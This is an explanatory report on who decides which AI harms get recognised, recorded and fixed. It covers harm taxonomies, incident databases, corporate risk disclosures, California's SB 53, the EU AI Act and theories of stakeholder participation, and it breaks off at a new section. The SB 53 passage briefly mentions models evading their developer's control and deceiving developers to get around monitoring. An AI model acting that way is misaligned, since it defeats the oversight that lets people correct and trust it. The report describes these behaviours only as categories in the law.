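# Who decides which AI harms count and which get fixed

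## What does it mean for an AI harm to count?

An AI harm is a setback to the interests of a person or group that results from the design, deployment or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Hospitals, employers, banks, welfare offices and police forces use such systems, and a large research literature describes the harms that can result, such as patients missing out on care, screening tools marking down applicants for their sex, and programs failing to understand some speakers' voices. Researchers know much less about what happens next. A harm leads to change only if somebody recognises it, shows how large it is, puts it ahead of other problems and pays for a repair. In this report, a harm counts to the extent that it gets through these steps. The people with the power to take them are often not the people who suffered the harm.

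### Harms, wrongs and kinds of harm

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies, regulators and others respond to AI incidents, uses this definition of AI harm. It takes the definition from *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024), which builds on the work of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. For Feinberg, an interest is anything in which a person has a stake, such as bodily health or a tolerable environment, and a harm leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Whether someone has been harmed therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice has been harmed if they would otherwise have phoned a good nurse, but the case is much less clear if they would otherwise have had no advice.

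Diberardino and colleagues concede several weaknesses in the definition. A person can claim a stake in almost anything. People who have learned to expect little may not feel set back even when any outsider would say they were. And if one harm prevents a greater one, the comparison shows no harm.

They also distinguish between a harm and a wrong, which much writing on AI blurs. To wrong someone is to treat them unjustly. An automated system may justifiably select an employee for redundancy, which harms the employee without wronging them. A hiring algorithm may reject a woman because she is a woman when she has already accepted a job she prefers, which wrongs her but leaves her no worse off. A person who has been wronged usually has a stronger claim to repair than a person who has only been harmed. Calling something an AI harm therefore leaves open whether anybody is to blame.

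Harms also come in kinds. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five groups. On three of the five they found strong agreement about definitions:

- An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds money, work, care or another resource. One commercial algorithm assigned extra care to patients in a large hospital system and treated the past cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. The result was a bias against Black patients.
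- A representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. Online searches for first names common among Black people brought up advertisements containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for names common among white people.
- A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others. Speech recognition software got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

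One kind of harm can lead to another. If an employer uses that speech software on video job applications, poor transcription can keep a candidate from getting the job. Other taxonomies sort harms into different categories.

### Five decisions

An invented case shows how a harm can fail to count. A clinic buys a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms. When a parent writes in English that a six-week-old baby has a fever, the chatbot nearly always says the baby needs to go to a hospital at once. When a parent writes in Somali, a minority language in the area, the chatbot more often recommends fluids and rest. This difference is a quality-of-service harm that could lead to a baby's death.

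Someone first has to decide to name the harm. Parents who read only the Somali answers have nothing to compare them with, and may blame a bad outcome on luck or their own mistake. If a parent does complain, a receptionist or practice manager decides whether to record "unsafe advice" or "patient misunderstood". *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) applies the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term epistemic injustice to cases like this, in which listeners discount what a person knows because of who the person is, or because they do not recognise the experience as valid. People may also lack words for a harm. Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) argue in *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* that the common terms (surveillance, bias, opacity) cover only a small share of the damage that AI systems do. Shelby and colleagues admit that their own review has a related gap, because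 communities may describe harms in ways that never reach the academic literature.

Suppose the clinic does log the complaint and passes it to the vendor. The vendor's evaluation staff then decide how to measure the problem, and an overall average can hide it. Say that 4% of conversations are in Somali, and that the advice is unsafe in 30% of those and in 5% of the English ones. The overall rate of unsafe advice is then 6%, only one point above the English rate, so a vendor that publishes only the overall rate will see little to worry about. The staff also have to decide what "worse advice" means. It could mean false statements, or true statements phrased in a way that no Somali-speaking parent would understand. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators write down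 a precise definition before they build any test. Parents can dispute a written definition, but if evaluators skip that step, their choices are left inside a scoring script that few parents could dispute.

Ranking comes next, and it probably falls to a product manager at the vendor, for whom the clinic is one customer among many. A fault in appointment booking annoys every user, while the fever advice endangers a few, so a manager who counts affected users will repair the booking system first. Diberardino and colleagues suggest that designers should instead avoid wrongful harms first, then systematic harms they could have foreseen. Under that rule, the Somali problem would rank higher, particularly if the vendor released the Somali version without testing it. But the same manager would have to judge what is morally indefensible.

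Only the vendor can retrain the model, but the clinic can add a warning, pay for a telephone interpreter, switch off the Somali version or cancel the contract. A warning is the cheapest option but may change nothing. Switching off the Somali version ends the bad advice but leaves those parents without a service that everyone else has, so a quality-of-service harm becomes an allocative one. Sometimes no one is required to fix a harm. Xiao and colleagues cite a New York City law that requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish audit results, but not to act on what the audits find.

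Last, someone judges whether the fix worked. Most likely the vendor's staff rerun their own test, see a better score and close the case. The clinic may notice that complaints in Somali have stopped. That could mean the advice improved or Somali-speaking parents gave up on the chatbot. The complaints log would look the same either way, so someone would have to ask the parents to find out.

### Who has a stake

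The parents make no decisions in this example. Whether they should depends partly on their relationship to the system, which the field has a set of terms to describe.

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a system, including people who never use it. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never do but are still affected by it. In one project it describes, designers of a phone app for bus passengers came to see the drivers as key indirect stakeholders. At the clinic, the parent who types the question and a nurse who reads the transcripts are direct stakeholders, while the baby and an interpreter who loses shifts to the chatbot are indirect ones. Direct stakeholders are usually easy to list, but indirect effects spread widely and thinly, so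 designers can miss people whom a system badly affects. Friedman and colleagues want designers to justify leaving groups out as well as including them.

"Stakeholder" is a very broad term that also covers the vendor's investors. An affected community is a narrower group whose members bear a system's effects and share an identity, place or condition relevant to those effects. The clinic's Somali-speaking patients fit this definition, but the investors don't. A company can truthfully report that it consulted stakeholders without having spoken to anyone its product harmed.

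### How much say

Participation means involving people outside the developing organisation in decisions about a system, through anything from a questionnaire to a veto. The best-known scale of participation is the eight-rung ladder in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which drew on American urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities programmes (the last a federal scheme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods). Arnstein, who had advised the federal housing department on citizen participation, defined participation as citizen power.

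| Rung | What happens | What participants can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support | Nothing |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to "cure" the participants | Nothing in the programme |
| 3. Informing | Officials announce plans, often late, with no channel for reply | Nothing |
| 4. Consultation | Officials run surveys, meetings and hearings | Whatever officials choose to take up |
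| 5. Placation | A few residents sit on boards or advise | Details, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials share planning under agreed rules | The plan, through negotiation |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority of seats or a veto | The plan, with officials having to bargain |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | Policy, management and the terms on which outsiders may intervene |

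Arnstein classed the first two rungs as non-participation and the next three as tokenism. In her example of therapy, a hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent a father home with his seriously ill baby and told him to give it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care sessions instead of investigating the hospital. The board in effect treated the hospital's failure as the father's, which is how a harm drops out at the first of the five decisions. On the partnership rung, residents in Philadelphia won five of eleven seats on a policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and a right to review every plan before it went to the city council. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of those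 did so because residents forced them to.

The rungs of Arnstein's ladder measure decision power, the ability to change or block an outcome, which is not quite the same as influence. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents were only consulted, and they changed the plan because the planners chose to listen. They could have done nothing if the planners had not. Critics of AI development speak of participation washing when organisers use consultation to make a decision look legitimate though participants could not alter it. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, said that real life might need 150 rungs, and noted that neither the powerful nor the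 powerless are a single bloc.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reduces the scale to four modes. If the clinic's vendor *consults* parents, it might ask them to rank three versions of the fever message, and they can change only what the vendor thought to ask about. If it *includes* them, they debate a fixed set of options, such as a warning, an interpreter or a shutdown, and can influence the choice but not add to the list. Parents who *collaborate* draft answers and designs with the developers, so they change the options, although someone else may choose among them. Parents who *own* the process set its questions and procedures and decide the outcome, which could be that the clinic should not have a chatbot.

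That last possibility seems to be almost absent from practice. Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers on AI projects whose authors reported using participatory methods. All 80 projects involved people in the user interface. Only 8 involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose, 8 took their input on the model itself, and none let them rule out AI. The sample partly explains the zero, since a project that ended with no AI system would hardly appear as a paper about designing one. The two counts of 8 are harder to explain this way. Delgado and colleagues do not hold that every project should aim for ownership. Collins, Fackler and colleagues (2025), in *Critical conversations*, propose a chatbot to take medical histories in children's intensive care, and they would start families and staff at "collaborate". They would recruit families with past experience of intensive care,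 because those with a child there now are under too much stress.

A formal say also does little for people who do not know what they could ask for. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) adapts Arnstein's ladder of participation to AI, based on informedness, consent and agency, and warns that most people lack the technical knowledge to judge what they are joining. Arnstein had seen the same problem in surveys where poor mothers put playgrounds for small children at the top of their wish lists without having been told that free health insurance might be an option.

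### Two reasons to involve people

Advocates of participation give two main reasons for it. The first is that affected people know things that experts miss, as the Denver residents did. Diberardino and colleagues give the example of vaccine passports on phones, which look harmless to a designer who has never had cause to distrust doctors. But people from groups with a long history of medical mistreatment may be justified in refusing a vaccine, and a passport rule then shuts them out of public places. The argument has a limit, though. In the clinic example, Somali-speaking parents know best how the advice reads and what they did with it, but they cannot see that the English advice is safer unless someone compares the two.

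The other reason is that people have a right to a say, whether or not their input improves the product. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues on grounds of democratic legitimacy that decisions affecting the public should include input from those affected, including decisions about AI systems that shape access to loans and university places. In health care, *Public involvement in the Swedish health system* extends the claim to the people who pay for a service. Official guidance tends to combine the two reasons. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) finds documents that present participation as a way both to reveal bad consequences in advance and to shift decision power.

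The reason for involving people in a decision can affect who should be involved. McCoy, Warsh and colleagues (2019), in *Patient and public involvement*, argue that health researchers should stop treating patients and the public as one category. Patients contribute experience of a condition, which justifies involving them if it improves research or policy. Members of the public bring a degree of impartiality, rather like a jury, so involving them makes a decision fairer when interests conflict. An Australian study of public subsidies for fertility treatment applied this distinction by holding separate sessions for women who had undergone the treatment and for a cross-section of the population who had not. *Who should I involve in my research and why?* also holds that patients and carers cannot stand in for the public.

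The two reasons also call for different amounts of power. A developer who only wants knowledge can interview people without giving them any power, but a right to a say means little without some power over the decision. The clinic needs perhaps half a dozen Somali-speaking parents and an interpreter to rewrite the fever answers. McCoy and colleagues' reasoning would favour a cross-section of everyone the clinic serves for deciding whether next year's money goes to Somali-language advice or to evening appointments. But *The Right to AI* gives the right to the people a decision affects, whether or not they are impartial. If Somali speakers are 4% of the clinic's patients, a panel of 25 chosen to mirror those patients would include one Somali speaker, whom the other 24 could always outvote.

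## Whose harms do companies, databases and laws record?

A panel of patients can only discuss harms it has heard about. For most AI harms, outsiders depend on written records: public databases of incidents (events in which an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm), companies' reports to investors, and reports that some laws require developers to send to governments. The people who design these records divide harms into categories and often decide how serious a harm must be to be included. A harm that fits no category or isn't serious enough isn't recorded.

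### Who writes the categories

A harm taxonomy is a list of harm categories used to sort incidents, write policies or design tests. Shelby and colleagues wrote one with five categories, largely from inside one company, as nine of the eleven authors listed a Google affiliation. They searched a database of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm", followed up citations, and generally kept whichever term the literature used most. They then consulted product managers, software engineers, user-experience researchers, and ethicists and social scientists. People harmed by a system were not one of the groups they consulted. This suits a list meant to help developers foresee problems, but the search started from academics' own terms for harm, and Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the literature they reviewed reflects mainly Eurocentric worldviews.

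*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on reported cases as well as existing lists. From June 2023, more than 25 volunteers answered an open call from AIAAIC, a public repository that then held over 1,500 incidents and issues. They met at least every two weeks and took no money from companies or governments. To test their draft, they labelled 39 incidents from the repository, producing over 1,000 annotations, and revised definitions where they disagreed. The final list has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms, described in language meant for the general public. An open call still favours people who hear about it and have the time, and most of the authors work at universities in Europe and North America. When the paper was published, nobody outside the working group had tested the list.

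The broadest of the three taxonomies compiles existing ones. For *The AI Risk Repository*, a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched more than 17,000 records and asked experts for suggestions. They found 74 frameworks, extracted 1,725 risks and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Sorting the risks this way helps when writers use one word for different things. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal data or to freedom from government surveillance. But the repository inherits the gaps in its sources. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting, a figure that reflects how often people have written about these risks and is weak evidence of how serious they are.

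The same case looks different under different taxonomies. Suppose facial recognition software, which makes more mistakes on Black faces, wrongly matches a Black man to a picture of a thief. Police arrest him, and he spends a week in jail and loses his job.

| Taxonomy | Where the arrest fits | What the label brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Social system harm, which includes wrongful arrest; the software's uneven accuracy is also a quality-of-service harm | Damage to the legal system, and worse service for a group |
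| Abercrombie and colleagues | Human rights and civil liberties, plus psychological, reputational and financial harm | What the man lost |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, or lack of robustness | What was wrong with the software |

Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators list as many harms as they find and mark each one as actual or potential, so the lost job gets its own entry. If a coder has to pick one of Slattery and colleagues' subdomains, the lost job goes unrecorded, and the choice of subdomain affects the statistics. The arrest counts as a technical fault under "lack of robustness" and as an injustice to a group under "unfair discrimination".

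Slattery and colleagues have a second taxonomy, for causes, in which a coder records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk. Choosing "AI" points to the software, and choosing "human" points to the officers who relied on it. Coders put 21% of the risks in a third category, which covers both interactions between the two and unclear cases.

### How an incident gets into a database

The best-known public collections are AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). All three rely heavily on news reports, although AIAAIC also uses court records and research. They differ on what to count. The AIID's editors accept alleged harms and near misses as incidents. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm, and "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm.

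*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and an entry in one of these databases. The harm has to be detectable. Someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. In the clinic example, the Somali-speaking parents probably wouldn't get past the second filter, recognising an AI failure, because they never see the safer English answers. Even if a parent complained and the clinic logged it, the log entry would still have to reach a journalist.

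These filters favour some victims over others. If an American chatbot's shocking reply goes viral, it will very likely be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No one can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

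Even people who appear in the records rarely speak for themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the three collections. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that anyone could report. Infrastructure harms are also underreported. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, attributes the underreporting there to voluntary participation and a lack of sector-specific databases.

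So a rising number of entries doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the count also depends on how many people use AI and how readily they report problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AIID: public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage.

One entry may also cover far more harm than another. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one person's suicide, and twelve for 2025. Those twelve together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because some of them summarised warnings or company statements about large numbers of users.

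Developers could often supply better figures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed data on their own systems' failures, but outsiders cannot study those data or use them to hold anyone to account if developers keep them private.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, including those from AI, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these disclosures include the harms that the companies' AI systems later cause.

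They combined the three public collections into 9,001 separate incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They also gathered 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. Two of Anthropic's Claude models labelled the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings by risk type, using MIT's 24 subdomains. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

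The researchers then excluded most of the incidents. They removed 6,771 because no company that files with the SEC had provided or deployed the system, and another 329 because there was no suitable filing before or after the event. For the remaining 1,901, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it disclosed that risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

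| Outcome | Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, already covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but neither Alphabet's previous filing nor its next one mentioned that type of risk.

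Disclosure varied widely with the kind of harm and with who was harmed. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which in this study means errors, security weaknesses and false information. They did so for only 2% of social system harms (4 of 169 incidents), which means disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power. Companies missed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

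Companies that warn of many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They actually warned of 62% and 1%. Companies therefore did only slightly better than chance on system failures and far worse than chance on social system harms.

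Disclosure has grown quickly, with companies missing 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first six months of 2026. But companies do not seem to be learning mainly from their own mistakes. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Across all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents. For 245 of the 383 safety failures whose risk type the company did disclose, it named only itself as a victim, through lawsuits, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

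### Should companies report harms that cost them nothing?

A risk is material under US securities law if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Under this standard, called financial materiality, a harm to other people matters only if it may cost the company money. Under impact materiality, a company would also disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it money. European sustainability reporting combines the two standards, an approach called double materiality, but none of its ten topics is specifically about AI.

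The best argument for financial materiality is that investors need to know what could reduce the value of their shares, and other laws exist to protect everyone else. Its supporters also expect serious harms to appear in filings eventually, because they lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Allmendinger and colleagues found some evidence of this. People can complain or sue over discrimination and breaches of privacy, and companies disclosed these risks far more often than social system harms. Companies missed 85% of representational harms before 2024 and only 3% since. New regulation may have contributed to that change, but disclosure of many other AI risks rose at the same time, so the figures cannot show that legal pressure caused it.

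Supporters of impact materiality reply that some harms never affect the company itself. When disinformation spreads across a society, hardly anyone has a personal claim against the firm whose system helped spread it. They also argue that publicity can make companies act. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The division of labour is also incomplete, because reports of serious incidents under the European Union's AI Act go to authorities and not to the public.

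Allmendinger and colleagues favour adding impact materiality, but they also suggest that public authorities fine companies for harms to the public, which would make those harms matter to investors. Fines would leave the investor standard unchanged and would cover only harms that a regulator had already recognised.

The study can only partly settle this dispute, because it counts a match whenever a filing mentions the right type of risk, which can be a very low bar. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering its Bing chatbot later making things up. In a check of 94 covered incidents, the main model classified the harm as described in the filing in 89, but in 43 of those the passage was only a general warning. A stricter test would therefore find more missed incidents.

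If a filing only has to mention any risk in the same one of the seven domains as the incident, companies missed 42% of incidents overall and 58% of social system harms, down from 98% under the stricter test. Allmendinger and colleagues object that this would let a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers count as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem. That seems right, and companies still missed a larger share of social system harms than of system failures (33%). But the 98% figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the categories and which harms they put in the group. Shelby and colleagues list wrongful arrest as a social system harm, while Allmendinger and colleagues would count it as discrimination or a system failure.

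The data also leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The researchers also don't know what each incident cost, so they do not treat a missing disclosure as a breach of the law. An undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have failed to disclose a real cost.

### Where the law sets the bar

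California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings puts the number of companies under its jurisdiction at roughly five to eight. Much of the law turns on the term "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

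- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The number of victims was a political choice. An earlier draft analysed by the California State Assembly set it at more than 100 people. The definition's list of model behaviours excludes far more harms than the number does. If the clinic's chatbot ran on a frontier model and its fever advice led to the deaths of 51 babies in 51 homes, the case would still not meet the definition, because the deaths would hardly be a single incident and bad medical advice is not on the list.

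Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but a single injury is enough if it results from theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control over the model. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, even if nobody is injured, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can submit reports too, but the office only has to review those from developers. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office has to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals.

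The legislature drew the law this narrowly with the stated aim of alerting the government and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Other laws may cover a wrongful arrest or a biased hiring tool, but California won't learn about either from the incident reports.

The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for harm. As adopted in 2024, it defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single baby's death would meet this definition, and a wrongful arrest might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights.

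Which harms must be reported depends mainly on the type of system. Providers of "high-risk" systems report to national authorities, while providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists policing, employment, education and essential services among the high-risk uses. Systems outside the high-risk and prohibited groups face lighter transparency rules or none. Fry argues that regulators who rank risks this way reproduce existing views about whose interests matter most, because someone first has to decide who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable.

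Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that no EU body has to combine or publish the reports. Companies may not always be sure what they must report. In 2026, OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

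The timetable also affects which harms get recorded. The EU has postponed the main obligations for high-risk uses such as policing and hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duty to report incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so it may not apply to the supplier of the facial recognition software before then. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of such systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only postpones the problem. The amendments that delayed these obligations also expanded restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

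## Who counts as a stakeholder, and how are participants chosen?

These records can't replace asking the people a system affects, but someone first has to decide whom to ask. In an invented example, a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applicants' recorded video answers and passes only the top scorers to a human interviewer. The software often mishears people with speech impairments, who make up 2% of applicants, and marks them down. The chain decides to set up a panel to recommend changes. Applicants, shop staff, the vendor, shareholders and disability charities could all claim a seat.

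### The boundary problem

The chain could hold a vote on who should sit on the panel, but it would then have to decide who may vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that a democratic body needs a rule about who can take part. If a second body votes on that rule, someone has to decide who belongs to the second body, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democracy cannot settle who takes part, because a vote presupposes a group of voters. Arrhenius disputes that conclusion in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*.

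Some who think the problem of deciding who belongs in a democracy can't be solved would keep the existing units, mainly nation-states. Applied to AI, this approach would let companies choose the participants, because they own most AI systems. Others would let the people excluded by any boundary challenge it at any time. Miller rejects the first position because people have redrawn boundaries to good effect in the past, and the second because a democracy needs a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions.

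The best-known proposed solution is the all-affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Its supporters point to the injustice of parliaments that made laws for women without letting them vote, and to states that build nuclear power stations just inside their borders without asking their neighbours.

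In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin showed that the principle, applied to voting, would give everyone in the world a vote on everything. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. The supermarket chain might keep the software, replace it or go back to paper forms, and each choice would affect different people. To be safe, an organiser would have to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Many critics reject the principle for this reason, but Goodin is much more willing to widen the vote. In a later chapter, published in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), he argues that voting by territory made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours, but that a government's decisions about war or farm exports now affect people far away.

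Warren replies that the critics count too many effects. In Warren's version, a person's claim to be included grows with how much a decision affects their ability to govern and develop their own life. A rejected applicant would then have a much stronger claim than a shareholder whose dividend barely moves. People can also exert influence without a vote, through protest, legal claims or an advocacy group. This makes the principle far more workable, but somebody still has to judge which interests are essential, and in this case that would probably be the chain.

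Miller doubts that being affected gives anyone a right to take part in a decision, though he accepts that decision-makers should sometimes consult affected people and, more rarely, include them. Job candidates, for example, have a great deal at stake in an appointment, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand only fair consideration. But Miller's example concerns who gets a particular job, while the supermarket's panel would set rules for all future applicants. People who applied last year could help write those rules without favouring themselves.

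A rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. Miller thinks this is usually the better guide to who should vote, because people who have to obey rules risk being dominated by those who make them. Goodin answers that this principle would also give a great many foreigners a vote, since states now claim the right to prosecute people anywhere for acts such as planning terrorism. Warren objects that it ignores effects that do not come from law. That gap is serious for AI, because hiring software can keep people out of work without binding anyone. Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, avoid the gap by applying the idea of domination directly to AI systems, asking whether one stakeholder's decisions about a system harm another who had no say in them.

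Miller points out that, besides adding people, an organisation can narrow where a decision applies or which questions it covers. If the chain cannot consult applicants in one of the countries where it operates, it could switch the software off there.

### Whom managers notice

Management theory has its own version of this problem. R. Edward Freeman's standard definition of a stakeholder, from 1984, covers anyone who can affect an organisation's goals or whom those goals affect, which could be almost anybody. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, therefore asked which stakeholders managers actually put first. They call this priority salience, and it depends on three attributes:

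- Power is the ability to make a company do something it would not otherwise have done, through force, money or symbolic means such as prestige.
- Legitimacy is a general perception that a group's actions are proper by the norms of its society.
- Urgency is the degree to which a claim calls for immediate attention, because delay is unacceptable to the people making it and the matter is very important to them.

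A legitimate group gets managers' attention only if it also has power or a claim that looks urgent. All of this depends on perceptions, which can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people living beside a nuclear plant that is about to melt down. They have a serious claim but may not act on it because they don't know about the danger. Rejected job applicants are in a similar position if nobody tells them that software marked them down.

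Mitchell and colleagues were describing what managers do and said explicitly that they were not recommending it. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, a study from two Indian research centres, turn the three attributes into criteria for choosing participants. Following the researcher Gloria Miller, they add harm as a fourth criterion, defined as how badly a project could affect someone's interests. *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects* (2022) justifies treating AI separately by noting that AI projects can cause harm and affect human and civil rights on a global scale. Jauhar and colleagues imagine software that predicts whether prisoners awaiting trial will commit crimes. The prisoners have no power over the project, but a wrong prediction could hurt them directly.

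The supermarket's managers might rate the candidates for their panel like this:

| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of recruitment | Yes | Yes | Yes, shops need staff by Christmas | No |
| Software vendor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disability charity | Yes, through the press | Yes | No | No |
| Rejected applicants with speech impairments | No | Yes | No, few know why they failed | Yes |
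| People who saw the video requirement and never applied | No | No, they are not applicants | No | Yes |

If the panel has three seats and power counts most, the first three groups take them, and nobody the software harmed gets a seat. On the original criteria, the rejected applicants have only legitimacy. Adding harm as a criterion gives them a second attribute, and Jauhar and colleagues treat anyone with two or more as an important stakeholder. The people who never applied may have lost just as much, but they still have fewer than two attributes and would get a seat only under a rule that put harm first.

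Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) present *ECHO*, a method for foreseeing AI harms, and try it out on hiring. They call the last two groups passive stakeholders, because a system may affect them substantially though they play no part in building or running it, and they want developers to look for these groups in particular. Jauhar and colleagues would rank power last among the criteria organisers use to decide at which stage to involve someone, but they expect powerful stakeholders to get in anyway. They also admit that the ratings are subjective and that project managers usually make them. One remedy they suggest is to define stakeholders in law.

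### Five ways to fill the seats

Even if the chain agrees that rejected applicants count, it still has to choose some of them.

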